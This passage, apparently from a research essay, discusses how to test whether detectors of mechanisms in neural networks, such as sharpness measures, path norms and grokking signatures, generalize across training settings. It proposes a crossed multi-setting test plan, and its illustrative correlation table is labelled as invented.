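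The smallest example has one hidden unit and computes $v\cdot\text{ReLU}(ux)$. Multiplying a positive $u$ by 10 multiplies the unit's activation by 10, and dividing $v$ by 10 cancels the change. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and right answer 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, and any positive weights with $uv=1$ fit the example and compute exactly the same function. At such a point, the matrix of second derivatives is

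$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1\\ 1 & u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $u^2+v^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $u=v=1$ and about 100 at $u=10$, $v=0.1$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalize equally well.

Dinh and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces minima this lopsided. Networks trained in similar ways may have similar scales, in which case sharpness may well rank them correctly. But sharpness can mislead when settings differ in something that affects scale. In the example, $u^2+v^2$ is also the squared weight norm, so weight decay lowers sharpness directly by pulling $u$ and $v$ towards equal sizes. A sharpness detector could therefore separate runs with and without weight decay even if both had learned the same function.

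Adaptive sharpness fixes this by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. Raising $u$ by 1% and $v$ by 1% has the same effect on the loss at both points. But the fix didn't settle whether sharpness predicts generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested rescaling-invariant versions of sharpness on transformers and convolutional networks. In several cases, sharper minima consistently did better on data unlike the training data.

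Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (*Hide & Seek*, 2025) suspect that adaptive sharpness fails on transformers because attention allows many more weight changes that cancel out than rescaling does. An attention layer uses its query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ only through the product $QK^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $Q$ with $QA$ and $K$ with $K(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves that product unchanged. If $Q$ and $K$ each have 64 columns, $A$ has 4,096 adjustable entries, while rescaling individual columns adjusts only the 64 on its diagonal.

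Their version, geodesic sharpness, treats all weights related by such a change as a single point and measures distances between these points. A first-order approximation recovers the existing adaptive measures, and they found the higher-order terms essential. With those terms, they report a strong correlation with generalization for image and language transformers. A detector would also need the correlation to have the same sign in every setting, because otherwise a threshold that flags poor networks in one setting would flag good ones in another.

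For ReLU-type networks, *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) corrects flatness for both rescaling and the order of the hidden units, which is equally arbitrary, and proves theorems connecting the corrected flatness to generalization. These corrections remove a known source of false differences between settings. Establishing whether the corrected measures rank networks reliably across settings still requires the kind of test Dziugaite and colleagues ran.

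The path norm shows why the separate test is necessary. Rescaling the layers doesn't change it, and it did reasonably well in both large studies. But Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found that small changes to training could change it enormously. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. The test error barely differed between the three setups.

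Zhang and Louis compare measures by computing how much each one varies among networks with nearly the same test error, then subtracting the part due to the random seed. Path norms and several other popular measures scored badly. Parameter counts scored almost perfectly, but only because changing the optimizer doesn't change the number of parameters, so stability alone is not enough. Zhang and Louis also found a fairly stable measure that gave nearly the same values for three datasets of very different difficulty, although it should have changed with difficulty.

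One objection to this kind of audit is that optimizers can change what a network learns, and a good measure should respond when they do. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to measures that change substantially when the predictions stay essentially the same. The comparable step for a detector is to check in each setting whether the mechanism itself has changed.

### Mechanisms as traits and settings as methods

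Psychologists dealt with a similar problem in personality testing. Questionnaires about anxiety and ambition can give correlated scores just because some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check for this. A researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods, such as questionnaires and ratings by friends, and lists the correlations between all the scores. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method, which is part of discriminant validity.

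To apply the matrix to detectors, we can replace traits with mechanisms and methods with settings. A person can complete two questionnaires, but a trained network belongs to only one setting, so the unit shared between settings has to be a training problem, such as a particular modulus with a particular set of training pairs.

Suppose a researcher picks 40 such problems and trains networks on each with the square activation and with ReLU. One detector gives a score for feature repulsion and another gives a score for circular arithmetic, so every problem has four scores. The correlations below are invented:

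| | Repulsion, square | Circular, square | Repulsion, ReLU | Circular, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion, square | 0.90 | | | |
| Circular, square | 0.60 | 0.92 | | |
| Repulsion, ReLU | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.88 | |
| Circular, ReLU | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The values on the diagonal compare two sets of seeds for the same problems and show that all four scores are repeatable, so both detectors would seem excellent on the diagonal alone. The scores for circular arithmetic have a correlation of 0.70 between the two activation functions. This is higher than the correlations between different mechanisms within one setting (0.60 and 0.55), so this detector passes both of Campbell and Fiske's tests. The repulsion detector fails because its scores have a correlation of only 0.15 between the two activation functions, much lower than their correlation with the other detector's scores within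 each setting.

The matrix has several limits. A correlation can't be computed from scores that don't vary, so if an alarm never goes off in one setting, the researcher would have to use the underlying ratio instead. A low correlation between settings could also mean that the mechanism differs between them. A high correlation can simply reflect training speed, if some problems take longer to learn under every activation function. The two mechanisms must also vary separately across the problems.

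### A test plan for a new detector

Suppose a researcher has a new detector for circular arithmetic and wants to know how general it is. The researcher first decides which settings the claim will cover. A manageable range would be modular addition trained with AdamW, with two architectures (MLP and transformer), three activations (square, ReLU and GELU) and three stated values of weight decay, which gives $2\times3\times3 = 18$ settings.

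Before training the test networks, the researcher should write down the threshold (or, if it must adapt to each setting, the rule for adapting it), the measuring window, the definition of the grokking step and the rule for excluding runs. They should also specify the direct check that will establish whether a network contains the mechanism, such as removing its key frequencies. A detector that needs labelled examples from every new setting can still be useful, but the claim is then about the whole calibration procedure, and the results should include the number of examples needed.

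Testing all 18 combinations of the factors reveals any interactions between them. With ten runs that contain the mechanism and ten matched controls in each setting, the plan needs at least 360 networks. That is realistic at this scale, since Ootani trained 600 for the experiment on processor threads alone. Ten runs would almost certainly expose a detector that misses half its targets, because it would have only a 0.1% chance of detecting the mechanism in all ten. A detector that misses one in ten would have a 35% chance, so detecting lower miss rates requires more seeds.

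The eighteen settings contain only three activation functions, so a claim about activation functions in general would rest on three cases. If there are too many combinations to test them all, the researcher can test every combination of the few factors most likely to matter and draw the values of the others at random for each setting. The random draws also come closer to satisfying the assumption behind the confidence limits above.

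The researcher should tune the detector on some settings and test it on others. Splitting by seed is not enough, since every setting then appears in both halves. Someone who tuned the $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ alarm on eight of Xu's square runs and tested it on the other seven would have gotten a perfect score. Tuning on the square and testing on ReLU would have exposed the failure. In the example, the researcher could leave all six GELU settings unused until the threshold is final. Holding out six of the 18 settings at random would be an easier test, because the researcher would already have tuned the detector on GELU in other combinations.

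Two checks from Zhang and Louis are worth adapting. The first tests whether a measure keeps changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. A grokking detector has to respond to changes in that period, so for grokking the check should start when the network's held-out predictions stop changing. The second uses their proof about networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights. For these networks, training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule gives the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with much larger weights. Such a pair of runs is a very clean control for any detector that uses the weights.

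A report of the results should list detections and false alarms for every setting and show the worst figures prominently. Settings in which the researcher couldn't establish whether the mechanism was operating should be listed separately, because they are neither successes nor failures. The researcher should also repeat the test in the worst setting with new seeds, because even if a detector had a true detection rate of 95% in all 18 settings, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of them showed 8 or fewer detections out of 10. Two detectors should be compared on the same settings, because testing more settings can only lower the worst result.

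The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern of results.

| Result | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors in every setting, including those held out | General over the stated range, as far as tested | Widen the range |
| Works where tuned, but misses the mechanism in held-out settings | Setting-specific | Find the component responsible |
| No alarms in one setting, and no direct evidence of the mechanism there | Undecided | Check for the mechanism directly |
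| No alarms in one setting, and good evidence that the mechanism is absent | Correct result | Count the setting as a control |
| Alarms in matched controls | Something else produces the signature | Look for the other cause |
| Scores separate the runs in every setting, but no single threshold does | The signature may be general, but the threshold is not | Fix a calibration rule and test it on new settings |
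| Each change works alone, but two together cause failures | The components interact | Narrow the claim to the combinations that work |

### Is grokking too artificial to justify this?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, would question whether a grokking detector deserves so much work. They point out that grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as datasets grow. On other kinds of data, researchers have typically had to inflate the starting weights to produce it, and by the time they wrote, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic conditions had failed. An explanation that applies only to grokking may therefore be of little practical use to people who train large models, which don't have this problem.

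Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to illustrate the danger of relying on a theory's fit to known results. They round a network's parameters, count how many are prime numbers, and show that the count follows test accuracy through a published example of grokking. The count also tracks test error in double descent, where the error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. It needs no test labels, and some serious detectors have only about as much evidence behind them. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that a theory fitted to known results must also predict something beyond them. Holding out whole settings is one way to test whether it does.

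They still think such phenomena are valuable as test beds for broader theories, partly because researchers with modest resources can run the experiments. They also recommend several practices that the test plan relies on, including preregistration, publishing negative results and stating the conditions under which a finding holds. Small grokking networks are also useful for testing detectors because researchers can sometimes work out what the network computes and check an alarm against it, which they usually can't do with a large language model.

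This reply works better for failures than for successes. One well-checked failure in a small network, however artificial the task, refutes the claim that a signature appears in all neural networks. But success in 18 small settings is only weak evidence about a language model, which is outside the range tested.

The objection suggests that a full crossed test is more useful for measures that researchers also compute on large networks, such as effective rank, sharpness and probes. Finding a failure on modular addition takes little compute and could prevent a mistake elsewhere. The full test is less useful for a detector of circles in the embedding of an addition network, because held-out accuracy already shows whether such a network has generalized and few other tasks have answers that lie on a circle.
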